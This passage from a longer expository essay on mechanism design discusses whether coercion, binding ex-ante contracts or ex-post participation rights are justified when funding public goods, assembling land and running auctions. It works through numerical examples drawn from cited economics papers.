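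In Healy's example, two people, here called Dan and Eve, each have 50 in money, and the good costs 10 per unit. An amount y of the good is worth 21y − 2y² to Dan and 77y − 9y² to Eve. Their combined payoff is highest at 4 units, which cost 40. If they split the cost equally, Dan's payoff is 82. If he withholds his 20, Eve's money still buys 2 units and his payoff is 84, so he withholds.

The planner can fix this by charging Dan more. If Dan pays 30 and Eve 10, Dan's money buys three of the four units. He gets 72 if he pays and 69 if he withholds. Eve gets 204 if she pays and 200 if she withholds, so both pay. The person most tempted to leave has to pay most of the cost, so that the good shrinks a lot if he goes. But only one person can pay most of the cost, so the planner can't use this fix when several people are tempted.

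In some cases no division of the cost works. Suppose each pound spent on a park produces £1.50 of benefit, spread evenly over ten residents. A resident gets back only £0.15 for each pound she pays, so she withholds whatever sum the planner asks of her. All ten would gain if they all paid, but because each can refuse, no park is built.

Healy's main theorem extends this to growing economies. He replaces each person with many copies, who divide that person's endowment equally, and he scales their preferences so that losing a tenth of one's endowment hurts as much as before. If the amount of the good stayed above some fixed level as the number of copies grew, somebody would have to pay at least the average share of its cost. That share is a sizeable part of her small endowment but buys only a tiny part of the good, so with enough copies she prefers to withhold it. The amount of the good therefore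 shrinks towards zero, and in the limit everyone keeps their endowment.

The theorem depends on the shrinking endowments. If newcomers arrive with as much money as everyone else, one person who likes the good enough to spend everything on it can keep funding it alone, although the amount won't necessarily grow with the economy.

Healy concludes that "coercion is absolutely necessary" for a planner to reach desirable outcomes. The planner can impose fines or threaten to produce nothing if anyone withholds money. The threat is hard to believe, since a planner who has collected most of the money would usually do better to spend it on the good. She might promise to give the money to an outsider instead, but Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out that the outsider would then gain by bribing one person to withhold.

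### Treaties that countries need not join

Nobody can fine a country for staying out of a treaty. Saijo and Yamato (2001), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, criticise earlier economists who claimed to have solved the free-rider problem with mechanisms that work once everyone takes part, but who had assumed that everyone would.

In their example, two parties each have 10 units of a private good and can turn any of it into a public good, one for one. A party with x of the private good and y of the public good has utility x^0.6 × y^0.4. If both join an efficient agreement, each contributes 4 and ends up with 6 of the private good and 8 of the public good, for a utility of 6.73. If one stays out, the other still finds it best to contribute 4, and the one outside has 10 of the private good and 4 of the public good, for a utility of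 6.93. The agreement easily passes the usual test of individual rationality, which compares 6.73 with the utility of zero a party gets if there is no public good, but each party would still rather stay out and let the other join.

The temptation to stay out grows with the number of parties. If ten countries join on the same terms, each has 6 of the private good and 40 of the public good. A country that stays out while the other nine join has 10 and 36, and its utility is 30 per cent higher than if it had joined, compared with 3 per cent when there are only two countries.

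Saijo and Yamato prove that the problem is general. With two parties, no mechanism can always make joining worthwhile if it produces feasible results and lets a lone participant do what is best for her. With three or more, the same is true of any mechanism that treats identical participants alike and is efficient for those who join. Both results hold however one expects the parties to play the mechanism.

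They treat ratification of a treaty as participation. Their examples are the League of Nations, which the United States never joined although President Wilson had promoted it, and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which President Bush announced in March 2001 that the United States would not ratify. The protocol could not take effect until enough countries had joined, a milder version of the threat to produce nothing, and it took effect in 2005 without the United States. People don't always behave as the theory predicts. Saijo and Yamato report that in laboratory experiments on the problem, run with other colleagues, cooperation emerged because participants were willing to act out of spite.

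### Owners who can block a sale

Refusal can also destroy value when the person who refuses gets no free ride. Suppose a developer needs every parcel of a site that belongs to many owners. Any one of them can then block the whole deal.

Suppose each plot on a site is worth 0.8 to a developer and between 0 and 1 to its owner, with every value equally likely. If the site is large, a sale is almost certain to be efficient, because the owners' average value will be close to 0.5. But every owner has to accept, and even if the developer offers the full 0.8 per plot, each accepts with probability 0.8. With two owners the sale goes through 64 per cent of the time, with ten 11 per cent, and with fifty about once in 70,000 attempts. Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, cite a theorem by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite that no scheme avoids this problem without compulsion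 or outside money. The chance of a sale approaches zero as the number of owners grows, because the buyer has to pay each of them close to the highest value any owner could have.

Many governments allow compulsory purchase for this reason. The American constitution permits the government to take land for public use in return for "just compensation", a power called eminent domain. Kominers and Weyl argue that this compensation, usually based on an expert's assessment, is far below what residents would have accepted. After a 2005 Supreme Court decision left owners with little legal recourse, many American states restricted the practice, and the holdout problem returned. Britain once let four-fifths of the owners bind the rest, and Kominers and Weyl cite the historian Philip Hoffman's argument that this largely explains why Britain industrialised before France.

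Their own proposal, Concordance, fixes in advance each owner's share of any offer, for example by using tax assessments. The owners report their values, and the sale goes ahead if the offer is at least as large as the total. An owner whose report changes the decision pays a tax, which in one version is the Clarke tax. Suppose two owners have equal shares, and their plots are worth 100 to one and 950 to the other. An offer of 1,200 exceeds the total of 1,050, so the sale goes through and each receives 600. The owner who valued her plot at 950 loses 350. She could block the sale by exaggerating her value, but she would then pay a tax of 500, the gain that the other owner would have made from the sale.

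She is in Carol's position, but Concordance gives her some protection. An owner who does not try to influence the decision always receives her share of an offer that covers the owners' total value, as estimated from the others' reports. How much this helps depends on how closely the assessed shares match what the plots are worth to their residents.

### A right to one's endowment

In a private sale, the right to refuse has a practical basis, since the designer usually can't stop people from keeping what they have. Healy reports that Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied the same test to public goods on moral grounds, arguing that each person has a natural right to her endowment and to the welfare she would get from consuming it. Carol would therefore be entitled to be at least as well off as if she had kept her 30.

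This right doesn't entitle Carol to use a bridge that others have paid for. The council could respect the right by taking 25 from Alice and giving 5 to Bob and 20 to Carol, and Alice would still gain 15. But the council doesn't know the losses, and if it paid compensation on request, Alice would report a loss too. A defender of compulsion can therefore accept that Carol has been wronged and still argue that the council can't build the bridge without wronging someone.

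The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in 1896 that public spending should need almost unanimous approval, to limit how much people pay against their will. Winer, Tridimas and Hettich (2008), in *Social Welfare and Coercion in Public Finance*, try to measure this coercion. They compare a person's actual utility with what she would have if she could choose the amount of the public good herself while bearing the same share of its cost. In their example, a group in a room must agree on one temperature and share the heating bill. Some will be too hot and some too cold, and even those who like the temperature may think they pay too much for it.

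If we ignore the Clarke tax, Bob and Carol would each rather have no bridge than pay a third of its cost, so the measure of coercion is 5 for Bob and 20 for Carol. A planner who looks only at total value builds the bridge, but one who may impose no more than 10 of coercion in total does not, and the residents forgo a gain of 15. Winer and colleagues treat this as a trade-off that a society has to settle, and don't say how much coercion is too much.

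William Baumol argued that people choose to be coerced. This account of his argument comes from his critic Murray Rothbard, in an essay excerpted in Mises Wire's *The State as a Voluntary Institution*. Each person would most like the state to make everyone else pay for a service such as military protection. Since that isn't possible, each has to choose between a world where nobody has to pay, and the service probably doesn't exist, and one where everyone has to pay, including her. People prefer the second, so in Baumol's view the state's compulsion is really voluntary.

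Rothbard replied that if people preferred to pay, they would do so without a tax collector. Healy's example shows that this doesn't follow. Dan gets 82 if he and Eve both pay and 50 if neither does, so he would vote for a law that makes both of them pay. Without the law he doesn't pay, because he gets 84 if Eve alone pays. Rothbard anticipated this kind of answer and called it circular, because he thought people shirk only when the state separates what they receive from what they pay. He is right about goods that a seller can withhold from people who don't pay, such as his example of a theatre, which serves many people jointly and doesn't need the state to run it. But Dan shirks even though there is no state in Healy's example.

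Rothbard had a better reply, which was that majority approval is not unanimity. Baumol has to assume that everyone prefers universal compulsion to none, so one person who does not is enough to refute him. Carol is such a person, since she would rather have no bridge than pay 30 for it.

He also denied that free riders do any harm. If two people pay for a dam and a third benefits, nobody has lost anything, just as nobody owes a tax for enjoying the sight of a neighbour's garden. That is true once the dam exists, but free riding can prevent it from being built. Alice and Bob could build the footbridge without Carol, since it costs 90 and is worth 95 to the two of them. But Bob would pay at most 25, so Alice would have to pay at least 65, and each would have reason to understate what the bridge is worth to them.

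### What people would choose before they knew their interests

Baumol's argument works better if people choose before they know what they will want. In *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, Bierbrauer (2009) imagines a constitutional stage at which people know only the odds of valuing public goods highly or not at all. They choose between a weak, ex ante participation constraint and a strong, interim one. Bierbrauer calls coercion legitimate if people would choose the weak constraint.

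If the planner cares only about the residents' interests, the residents would choose compulsory participation. Under the weak constraint, an efficient mechanism exists that needs no outside money and, unlike the Clarke tax, wastes none. It charges each person the average effect of her report on others instead of the actual effect, so the money can go back to the group. Under the strong constraint, efficiency is impossible once the group is large enough. This result is the public-goods counterpart of the Myerson–Satterthwaite impossibility theorem for private trade.

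But a planner may keep some of the gains. Suppose a park is to be built for three residents, each equally likely to value every hectare at 1 or at 0. A park of q hectares costs q²/2, so the efficient size equals the number of residents who want a park. A planner who faces only the weak constraint builds a park of that size and charges each resident, on average, everything it is worth to her. He expects a profit of 1.5, and the residents expect no net gain unless he returns some of the profit to them.

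Under the strong constraint, the planner cannot charge people who have no use for the park. Those who do want it can pretend they don't, so he has to leave them as much as they would gain by pretending. To make pretending less attractive, he builds a smaller park whenever someone reports no interest. He builds 3 hectares if all three residents want a park, 1 if two do, and nothing if only one does. The total expected gain falls from 1.5 to 1.125, but each resident now expects a gain of 0.125 however selfish the planner is.

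| Share of his profit that the planner returns | Resident's expected gain, weak constraint | Resident's expected gain, strong constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.125 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.375 |

In this example the residents should accept coercion if the planner returns more than half of his profit. Bierbrauer proves that such a cut-off always exists in his model. He also finds that a state may create a selfish planner if it sells a profit-maximising firm the right to provide a public good. Such a firm should not be able to charge people more than the good is worth to them, even if it then provides too little.

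An experiment supports the idea that people judge rules differently once they know their interests. In *Flip a coin or vote*, Hoffmann and Renes (2016) had groups of three people decide on a joint project. Before each decision, each member chose between two of four possible rules: a majority vote, an efficient mechanism of the kind Bierbrauer relies on, keeping the status quo, and tossing a coin. The computer then applied the choice of one randomly picked member.

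People who did not yet know what the project was worth to them chose the more efficient rule. Once they knew, those who stood to lose from the project chose the status quo whenever it was available. When the alternative was a coin flip, which could not reliably protect them, they preferred the efficient rule because it gave them some influence. Hoffmann and Renes argue from these results that decision rules should be settled before particular issues come up, and that coercive power can be justified when it is too late to do so.

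### Rulers who serve themselves

Bierbrauer's planner differs from the residents only in how much money he keeps. Grüner considers rule-makers who want votes or their own preferred outcome, and compares two policies.

One example is compulsory vaccination. In the simplest version of Grüner's model, a vaccination protects only other people. Suppose everyone loses 0.8 if nobody gets vaccinated, and this loss falls in proportion to the share of people vaccinated. Getting vaccinated also causes each person a loss between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Left to themselves, people don't get vaccinated, and each loses 0.8. If everybody has to get vaccinated, the average loss is 0.5. But a person who would lose 0.9 from her own vaccination would rather nobody were vaccinated, and she would use a right to refuse. Grüner proves that if people have this right, no mechanism can improve on leaving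 them to themselves. His main model rules out payments between people, so nobody can compensate her, but in an appendix he reaches a similar conclusion for a public good when payments are possible.

Requiring policies to treat everyone alike is a weaker safeguard than the right to refuse vaccination, but it is enough. Under this requirement, two candidates competing for votes propose compulsory vaccination when the loss without it is above 0.5 and leave people free to choose when it is below, which is also the best policy. Without the requirement, candidates can win majorities by imposing vaccination on a minority, and a dictator would vaccinate everyone but himself.

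The other policy is restricting speech. Each person gains 1 from stating her own view in public and loses a small amount, say 0.1, whenever she hears someone state the opposite. Suppose six people hold view A and four hold view B. Under free speech, each supporter of A gets 0.6 and each supporter of B gets 0.4, for a total of 5.2. If the law forbids anyone to state view B, A's supporters get 1 each and B's supporters get −0.6 each, and the total falls to 3.6. The law formally treats everyone alike, since A's supporters may not state view B either. But a candidate who proposes it still wins the votes of the likely majority, so equal treatment doesn't protect the minority.

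In this case the right to refuse raises welfare. B's supporters, the minority, must expect to do at least as well as under free speech, so a ruler who wants to silence some of them has to silence some of A's supporters too. The policy is still biased towards the majority. Grüner attributes the difference between the two cases to who bears the harm. Everyone benefits from other people's vaccinations, whereas the two camps want opposite restrictions on speech.

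The right helps only if someone upholds it against the ruler. Grüner admits it is unclear why a dictator would respect it, except that a dictator may need a minimum of support to stay in power.

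## The case for agreements that bind before the outcome is known

Carol, who lost 20 on the footbridge, never agreed to pay for it, but someone who buys fire insurance does agree to pay. Suppose one house in a hundred burns down each year, a fire costs the owner 100,000, and a policy that covers the whole loss costs 1,000. (A real insurer would charge more, to cover its own costs.) After a year, 99 owners in 100 have paid 1,000, received nothing, and would have been better off without the policy. Insurance therefore fails the ex-post test, yet few people think the insurer owes those owners a refund.

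Defenders of binding agreements generalise from such cases. A player who accepts a gamble on fair terms has consented to its bad results as well as its good ones, so she has no complaint when a bad one comes up. She also actually consented, whereas the residents in Bierbrauer's constitutional stage merely would have agreed if someone had asked them early enough.

The policy would also not be worth buying if either side could back out once it was known whose house had burned. If owners could reclaim their premiums after a year without a fire, the insurer would be left with the 1,000 from the owner whose house burned, and could not pay her 100,000. If the insurer could back out, it would refuse every claim, since it loses 99,000 on each.

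The owner in this example would gladly pay somewhat more than 1,000 for the policy because it removes the financial risk of fire, which she already faced. The entry fee of 1/6 and the all-pay auction instead expose a bidder to a loss she could have avoided by not taking part. Her consent may justify holding her to those terms too, but she would need some other benefit to make them worth accepting.

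### Paying each player the expected benefit to the others

One such benefit is an efficient decision that needs no outside money. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, describe a talk at Stanford University in which Zeckhauser offered to sell a necktie to Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists who had devised the mechanism Zeckhauser was presenting. The audience helped estimate what the tie might be worth to Arrow.

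Suppose they thought any value between 0 and 1 was equally likely, and the tie was worth 0.4 to Zeckhauser. Without the mechanism, he would do best to ask 0.7, and no sale would take place if Arrow's value was between 0.4 and 0.7, although Arrow valued the tie more. Under the mechanism, Arrow also pays him the gain a buyer would expect at the asking price before learning his own value. At a price of p, this extra payment is (1 − p)²/2, which is 0.18 at 0.4 and 0.045 at 0.7. Zeckhauser now expects 0.18 in total if he asks 0.4. If he asks 0.7, he expects 0.09 from the sale and 0.045 from the extra payment, or 0.135 in total. He does best to ask exactly what the tie is worth to him, so the sale takes place whenever Arrow values it more. But Arrow owes the extra 0.18 even if he doesn't buy the tie.

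An externality is an effect of one person's choice on others, and Arrow's extra payment is the expected externality of the seller's price. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet give the general rule for any number of players, known as the expected-externality mechanism. Each player reports her type, and the mechanism chooses the outcome with the greatest total value according to the reports. For each player, it then calculates the others' average gain from the decisions her report leads to, using the odds of their types rather than their actual reports. She receives that amount (or pays it, if it is negative), and the other players fund it in equal shares.

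Each player does best by telling the truth if the others do too. Her reward equals the others' expected gain, so her own expected gain plus the reward equals the whole group's expected gain. The mechanism maximises that total when she reports her true type, so she cannot do better by lying.

The payments sum to zero because every reward comes from the other players. Unlike the Clarke tax, this money can safely stay in the group. A player's contribution to someone else's reward depends only on that person's report and on the odds, so she can't change it by misreporting.

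In a sale where the seller's value s and the buyer's value b are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a seller who reports s gives the buyer an average benefit of (1 − s²)/2. A buyer who reports b takes an average value of b²/2 from the seller. The buyer pays the seller the sum of these two amounts, which is 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.665 when s = 0.4 and b = 0.7.

As Cavallo points out, the mechanism can fail even the ex-ante condition in trade. In this sale, the seller expects to gain 1/3 and the buyer expects to lose 1/6. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that adding a constant payment can make both parties want to take part. If the seller pays the buyer 1/4 whatever happens, each expects to gain 1/12. But a buyer who then learns that her value is below about 0.41 expects a loss, and so does a seller whose value is above about 0.59. The contract therefore has to bind both of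 them before they learn their values.

Daske and March (2024), in *Efficient incentives with social preferences*, describe a version that works pair by pair, in which each player pays every other player what that player's report is worth to her on average. They note that such mechanisms often violate the participation constraints. For groups of at least three people who privately care about or resent each other's payoffs, they add a second set of payments that everyone welcomes and that is large enough to outweigh the losses. This works only if there is no limit on how much a player may have to pay.

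The mechanism also works only for some kinds of private information. Pratt and Zeckhauser give the example of a factory that alone knows how harmful its emissions will be on a given day. Its payments can depend only on what it says and does, so with the same treatment costs it would behave the same way on harmful days as on harmless ones. The simple rule also fails when a player's own type tells her something about the others' types. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call the assumption that it tells her nothing "very restrictive" and prove that a weaker condition is enough when the number of types is finite. d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet later found a still more general condition in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*.

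### Partners who sign before they know their values

Players in Cavallo's mechanism for partners like the two software companies don't need to trust each other's honesty. The mechanism pays each player what the others actually gain from the decision, so reporting truthfully is best for her whatever the others report. It then charges her a fee equal to the total gain expected given everyone's type except hers. A third party, such as the parent company of both partners, enforces the contract and keeps or covers the difference between the fees and the payments.

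If, in the same sale, the seller's value turns out to be 0.4 and the buyer's 0.7, the good changes hands. The seller receives the buyer's value of 0.7, less a fee of 0.7²/2 = 0.245. Since he gives up a good worth 0.4 to him, he gains 0.055. The buyer pays the seller's value of 0.4 plus a fee of 0.6²/2 = 0.18, the same amount that Arrow owed for the chance to buy the tie. She gains 0.12, and the third party keeps 0.125.

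Now suppose the values turn out to be 0.6 for the seller and 0.5 for the buyer. The seller keeps the good, but both still owe their fees, which are now 0.5²/2 = 0.125 for the seller and 0.4²/2 = 0.08 for the buyer. Each loses the full fee, and the third party collects 0.205 even though there was no sale. Under this contract, each side loses money two times out of three.

| Terms | Seller 0.4, buyer 0.7 | Seller 0.6, buyer 0.5 |
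|---|---|---|
| Expected-externality mechanism, with 1/4 returned to the buyer | Seller 0.015, buyer 0.285 | Seller 0.195, buyer −0.195 |
| Cavallo's mechanism with full fees | Seller 0.055, buyer 0.12, third party 0.125 | Seller −0.125, buyer −0.08, third party 0.205 |
| Cavallo's mechanism with equal shares | Seller 0.137, buyer 0.18, third party −0.017 | Seller −0.083, buyer −0.053, third party 0.137 |

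Anyone who minds losses more than she enjoys equal gains would turn down the contract with full fees, just as she would turn down the entry fee of 1/6. The equal-share version cuts the fees by a third and leaves each player an expected gain of 1/18. In this two-person sale, the players would still sign if a loss hurt them up to 2.4 times as much as an equal gain pleased them. But the third party sometimes has to put in money, for example when the values are 0.4 and 0.7.

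Cavallo simulated sales with up to 20 participants. With more buyers, the equal-share version gets riskier for the seller, who may have to pay a fee without making a sale. He therefore designed a third version, which gives the seller and the third party shares of about 35 per cent each and divides the rest among the buyers. With five participants, all of them and the third party would sign even if they weighed losses three times as heavily as gains. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that people typically weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and at that weight everyone would sign the third version at every group size Cavallo tried.

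These results support the case for binding contracts better than the mechanism with full fees does, because the players get something in return for the risk. The results also depend on truth being a dominant strategy. A loss-averse player in the expected-externality mechanism may do better to lie, since its rewards align her interests with the group's only if she cares about averages. Cavallo thinks binding contracts suit goods so new that even the owner doesn't yet know what they are worth, such as a band of wireless spectrum held by a start-up company. They suit an owner who knows his value less well, since he can stay away if he expects to lose.

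### A lottery that takes the buyer's whole gain

Binding contracts can be very profitable even when the players already know their own values. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) consider bidders who know things about each other that the seller doesn't. They find when an auction can earn her as much as if she knew what every bidder was willing to pay. The auction does this by attaching the right lottery to each bid.

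Suppose a seller has one buyer, who values her item at either 4 or 10 with equal probability, and only he knows which. After he signs the agreement, a signal arrives that is either "low" or "high" and matches his value with probability 0.8. (In an auction, the other bids can serve as the signal.) The item is worth nothing to the seller. If she ignores the signal, her best price is 10, which he accepts half the time, so she earns 5 on average. At a price of 4 she would always sell but earn only 4.

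*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) sets out the construction. The seller starts from a price of 4 and adds a side bet that is fair to a buyer whose value is 4 but not to one whose value is 10. For example, the buyer gets 1 if the signal is low and pays 4 if it is high. On average, this bet costs the low-value buyer 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 and the high-value buyer 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3. The high-value buyer would gain 6 by pretending his value is 4, so the seller doubles the stakes to make the bet cost him 6 on average. The contract for the low-value buyer then costs 2 if the signal is low and 12 if it is high, and the high-value buyer pays 10 whatever the signal.

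| Buyer's value | Signal | Probability | Payment | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Low | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | High | 0.1 | 12 | −8 |
| 10 | Either | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |

A low-value buyer pays 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 on average, so he breaks even. A high-value buyer who took the low-value buyer's contract would pay 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10 on average, so he gains nothing by lying. The item always sells, and the seller earns 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 on average, which is the whole surplus.

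The contract must bind the buyer before the signal arrives. Otherwise a low-value buyer would refuse to pay 12 for something worth 4 to him, and a high-value buyer could claim the low value and leave if the signal came out high. If the buyer may leave after the signal, the seller does best to charge 4 after a low signal and 10 after a high one. She earns 4 after a low signal and an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8 after a high one, or 6 on average. More generally, Tang, Tao and Wang (2026) note in *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* that a seller usually cannot extract the full surplus under ex-post individual rationality.

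In this example, binding the buyer adds 1 to the seller's revenue. Of this, 0.4 is new value, because a low-value buyer with a high signal would otherwise go without the item. The other 0.6 comes from high-value buyers with a low signal, who would otherwise have paid only 4. Only 0.4 of the gain therefore supports an efficiency argument for the contract.

Even when the buyer has a right to leave, the seller can sometimes profit from keeping the signal secret until he has made his report. Fu, Liaw and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Information Concealment*, find that secrecy can multiply her revenue by an arbitrarily large factor, because she can reward a buyer whose report matches the signal. If she never pays the buyer, and the distribution of his values given each signal satisfies a standard regularity condition, secrecy at most triples her revenue. In the example with values of 4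 and 10, secrecy adds nothing.

The construction works for any finite number of values, provided that no type's beliefs about the signal are an average of the other types' beliefs. When there are at least as many possible signals as types, almost all sets of beliefs satisfy this condition. In the model of *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem* (Kosenok and Severinov, 2002), groups of three or more with correlated types can almost always make efficient decisions, balance their budget and divide the expected surplus however they like, while each player, knowing her own type, still expects at least to break even by taking part. So the conflict between efficiency, budget balance and voluntary participation, which seemed a strong argument for compulsion, nearly disappears if players accept lotteries and pay when they lose.

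Lopomo and colleagues regard the result as a puzzle because it implies that private information is usually worthless to the people who have it, and that sellers should use complicated lotteries that are rare in practice. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists three assumptions that critics blame: that the buyers are risk neutral, that the seller knows the exact odds, and that the buyers know them too. The seller's knowledge seems to matter least, because she can sometimes use samples of buyers' values instead. The paper suggests criticizing the buyers' precise knowledge and the interim participation constraint.

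### Buyers who fear losses or cannot pay them

A low-value buyer who signs must be able to pay 12, three times what the item is worth to him. Suppose he can't lose more than 1.6, perhaps because he has no savings or a court would not enforce a larger loss. The seller can instead offer this buyer a contract in which he pays 3.6 for the item if the signal is low, and pays 1.6 and gets nothing if it is high. The low-value buyer breaks even on average, and a high-value buyer still gains nothing by pretending to be him.

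| Most the buyer can lose | Low-value buyer's contract | High-value buyer's contract | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pays 4 after a low signal, no sale after a high one | Pays 4 after a low signal, 10 after a high one | 6 |
| 1.6 | Pays 3.6 after a low signal, pays 1.6 for nothing after a high one | Pays 10 | 6.6 |
| 8 | Pays 2 after a low signal, 12 after a high one | Pays 10 | 7 |

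A limit on losses thus rules out full extraction, but the seller keeps most of the advantage of a binding contract while exposing the buyer to a fifth of the loss. (The item again goes unsold a tenth of the time, so the extra 0.6 comes entirely from the high-value buyers.)

Loss aversion has a similar effect. A buyer who gains 2 four times in five and loses 8 one time in five would refuse the original contract if losses counted even slightly more than gains. If losses count 2.25 times as much, as Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the seller could still offer him the item for 3.6 after a low signal and charge him 0.71 without giving him the item after a high one. She would earn about 6.5. The high-value buyer is also loss-averse, so a smaller penalty is enough to make him report his value truthfully.

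*Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier proof that full extraction fails under either limited liability or risk aversion. It adds that full extraction fails when bidders' payments can depend only on their bids, as in the most popular auctions. Lopomo and colleagues list further obstacles, including collusion among buyers and competition between sellers.

### Odds on which the two sides disagree

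The argument from consent depends on the player understanding the gamble. The lottery costs a low-value buyer 4 on average only if the signal is right 80 per cent of the time. If he thinks it is right 70 per cent of the time, he expects to pay 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5 and refuses, and the seller is back to earning 5. The opposite mistake is worse for him. If he thinks the signal is right 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 70 per cent, he expects to pay 3 and signs, but he pays 5 on average for something worth 4 to him. He consented to the gamble, but his expected loss comes from a mistake about the odds, which a seller who knew the true figure would have good reason not to correct.

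A seller can allow for some doubt about the buyer's beliefs. Suppose she knows only that his estimate of the signal's accuracy is between 75 and 85 per cent. She can charge the low-value buyer 1 after a low signal and 13 after a high one. For any estimate in that range, he expects to pay at most 4, while a high-value buyer taking the same terms would expect to pay at least 10. If the signal is right 80 per cent of the time, she earns 6.7. The low-value buyer's worst loss grows from 8 to 9. If the lowest plausible accuracy were 60 per cent, she would have to pay him 8 after a low signal and charge him 22 after a high one, so his worst loss would be 18.

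Lopomo and colleagues prove in general that full extraction is still possible with a small amount of doubt about beliefs but fails when there is enough doubt. Suppose a low-value buyer and a high-value buyer might both think the signal is no better than a coin flip. Any lottery that the low-value buyer would accept then also costs the high-value buyer at most 4 on average, so he will not pay 10. When the types' possible beliefs overlap richly enough, the seller must offer everyone the same contract, and the best one may be a fixed payment equal to the lowest value.

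The lottery also fails to separate buyers who have the same beliefs but different values. If some buyers value the item at 6 and expect the same signals as those who value it at 4, a lottery that costs one group 4 on average also costs the other 4, so the buyers who value the item at 6 keep a gain of 2. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that such overlaps are the normal case when one considers a wide enough range of beliefs. Lopomo and colleagues report that later work reached the opposite conclusion using a different mathematical definition of "normal", so it remains unsettled how often extraction should be possible in practice.

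Cavallo's contracts need less agreement. Each player and the third party must agree on how that player's value is likely to turn out, given the others' values, but the players need not agree with each other about anything. If a player's view is wrong, she may sign a contract she should have refused, but she still has no reason to lie once she has signed.

### Signals that only the seller sees

In the example, the seller earns 10 more from a low-value buyer if the signal is high. If nobody else can check the signal, she has a reason to say it was high, and a buyer who expects this will not sign. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki, 2025) studies sellers who use machine learning to predict what buyers will pay. It shows that such a seller could in theory extract the full surplus, but only with "highly non-credible designs" that depend on predictions the buyer can't verify.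 The paper therefore looks for the best auction in which the seller discloses her predictions. When a prediction is either exactly right or unrelated to the buyer's value, that auction is ex-post individually rational. Losers pay nothing, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

When only one party to a gamble can observe the result, the other has to trust that party as well as accept the odds. This is less of a problem in insurance, because both sides can usually see whether the house has burned down.

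Tang and colleagues show that a seller can use a doubtful prediction without such trust or any binding gamble. In their model, the prediction either equals the buyer's value or is a random guess, and only the buyer knows which. The seller sets a default price based on the prediction, keeps the prediction secret, and offers a discount to a buyer who can guess it. If the prediction is accurate, the buyer guesses it by naming her own value, and she pays that amount. If it is random, she usually guesses wrong and is offered the default price. She can decline at either price. The seller earns the buyer's full value when the prediction is accurate, and at least half of what the seller could have earned without a prediction when it is random.

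## The case for a right to leave once the outcome is known

The simplest argument for letting players leave once they know the outcome is that the seller doesn't need a deposit or a court to make them pay. A buyer who may decline any price, as in Tang and colleagues' model, never owes more than the item is worth to him. Bhalgat and colleagues point out that in a variety of settings the designer has to let buyers leave, because nobody can legally force the outcome on them.

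People often keep a right to quit even where courts enforce contracts. Compte and Jehiel (2007), in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design*, give the example of labour contracts, most of which let employees leave. Employers usually have less freedom to replace them, so the right may belong to only one side. Gerardi, Hörner and Maestri (2014), in *The Role of Commitment in Bilateral Trade*, observe that a seller who puts an object up at an auction house commits to the result, while bidders can drop out at any stage. In over-the-counter markets, traders deal directly with each other, and Shimer and Werning (2015), in *Efficiency and Information Transmission in Bilateral Trading*, find it hard to imagine anyone there committing to a trade before knowing the price.

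A further argument is that players who can leave don't need to know the odds. The buyer who overrated the seller's signal lost money on average, although he had agreed to the gamble. Goyal and Narayanan (2021), in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values*, describe a case in which a seller can protect buyers from such mistakes without losing revenue. Each bidder gets a signal about an item, and the item is worth the highest signal to all of them. (Each signal might be the value of the best use that a bidder has thought of.)

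Suppose an item is worth the higher of two bidders' signals, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller can pick a bidder at random and offer the item at 0.5. Even a bidder with a signal of 0 accepts, because the other signal averages 0.5. But one time in four both signals are below 0.5, and the buyer pays more than the item is worth. The seller can instead charge the buyer the other bidder's reported signal. The price still averages 0.5, but it never exceeds the value of the item, and a bidder can accept without knowing how the signals are distributed. Neither bidder gains by misreporting, since her own report affects neither her price nor her chance of getting the item. Goyal and Narayanan prove that the two kinds of sale earn the same on average when the seller must sell the item.

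A group can also allocate an object without outside money, without relying on members' beliefs about each other, and without forcing anyone to accept a loss. Mishra and Sharma (2018), in *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms*, consider heirs who must decide which of them inherits an object. In a scheme by Green and Laffont, the heirs pick one of themselves at random, hold a second-price auction among the rest, and give the proceeds to the one they picked. Each heir does best by bidding truthfully, and nobody loses by taking part. The heir who values the object most gets it unless the draw excludes her from the auction, so with 14 heirs she gets it 93 per cent of the time. Mishra and Sharma raise this to more than 99 per cent with a mechanism that is also ex-post individually rational. They think the requirement matters to politicians competing to host a sporting event, because voters will criticise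 them for losing and may suspect corruption if they also paid.

### Knowing the reports and knowing the coin tosses

When a mechanism is randomized, the ex-post condition can hold on average over the random draws or, more strictly, for every draw. The seller with a single buyer met the stricter version by charging him only when he got the item.

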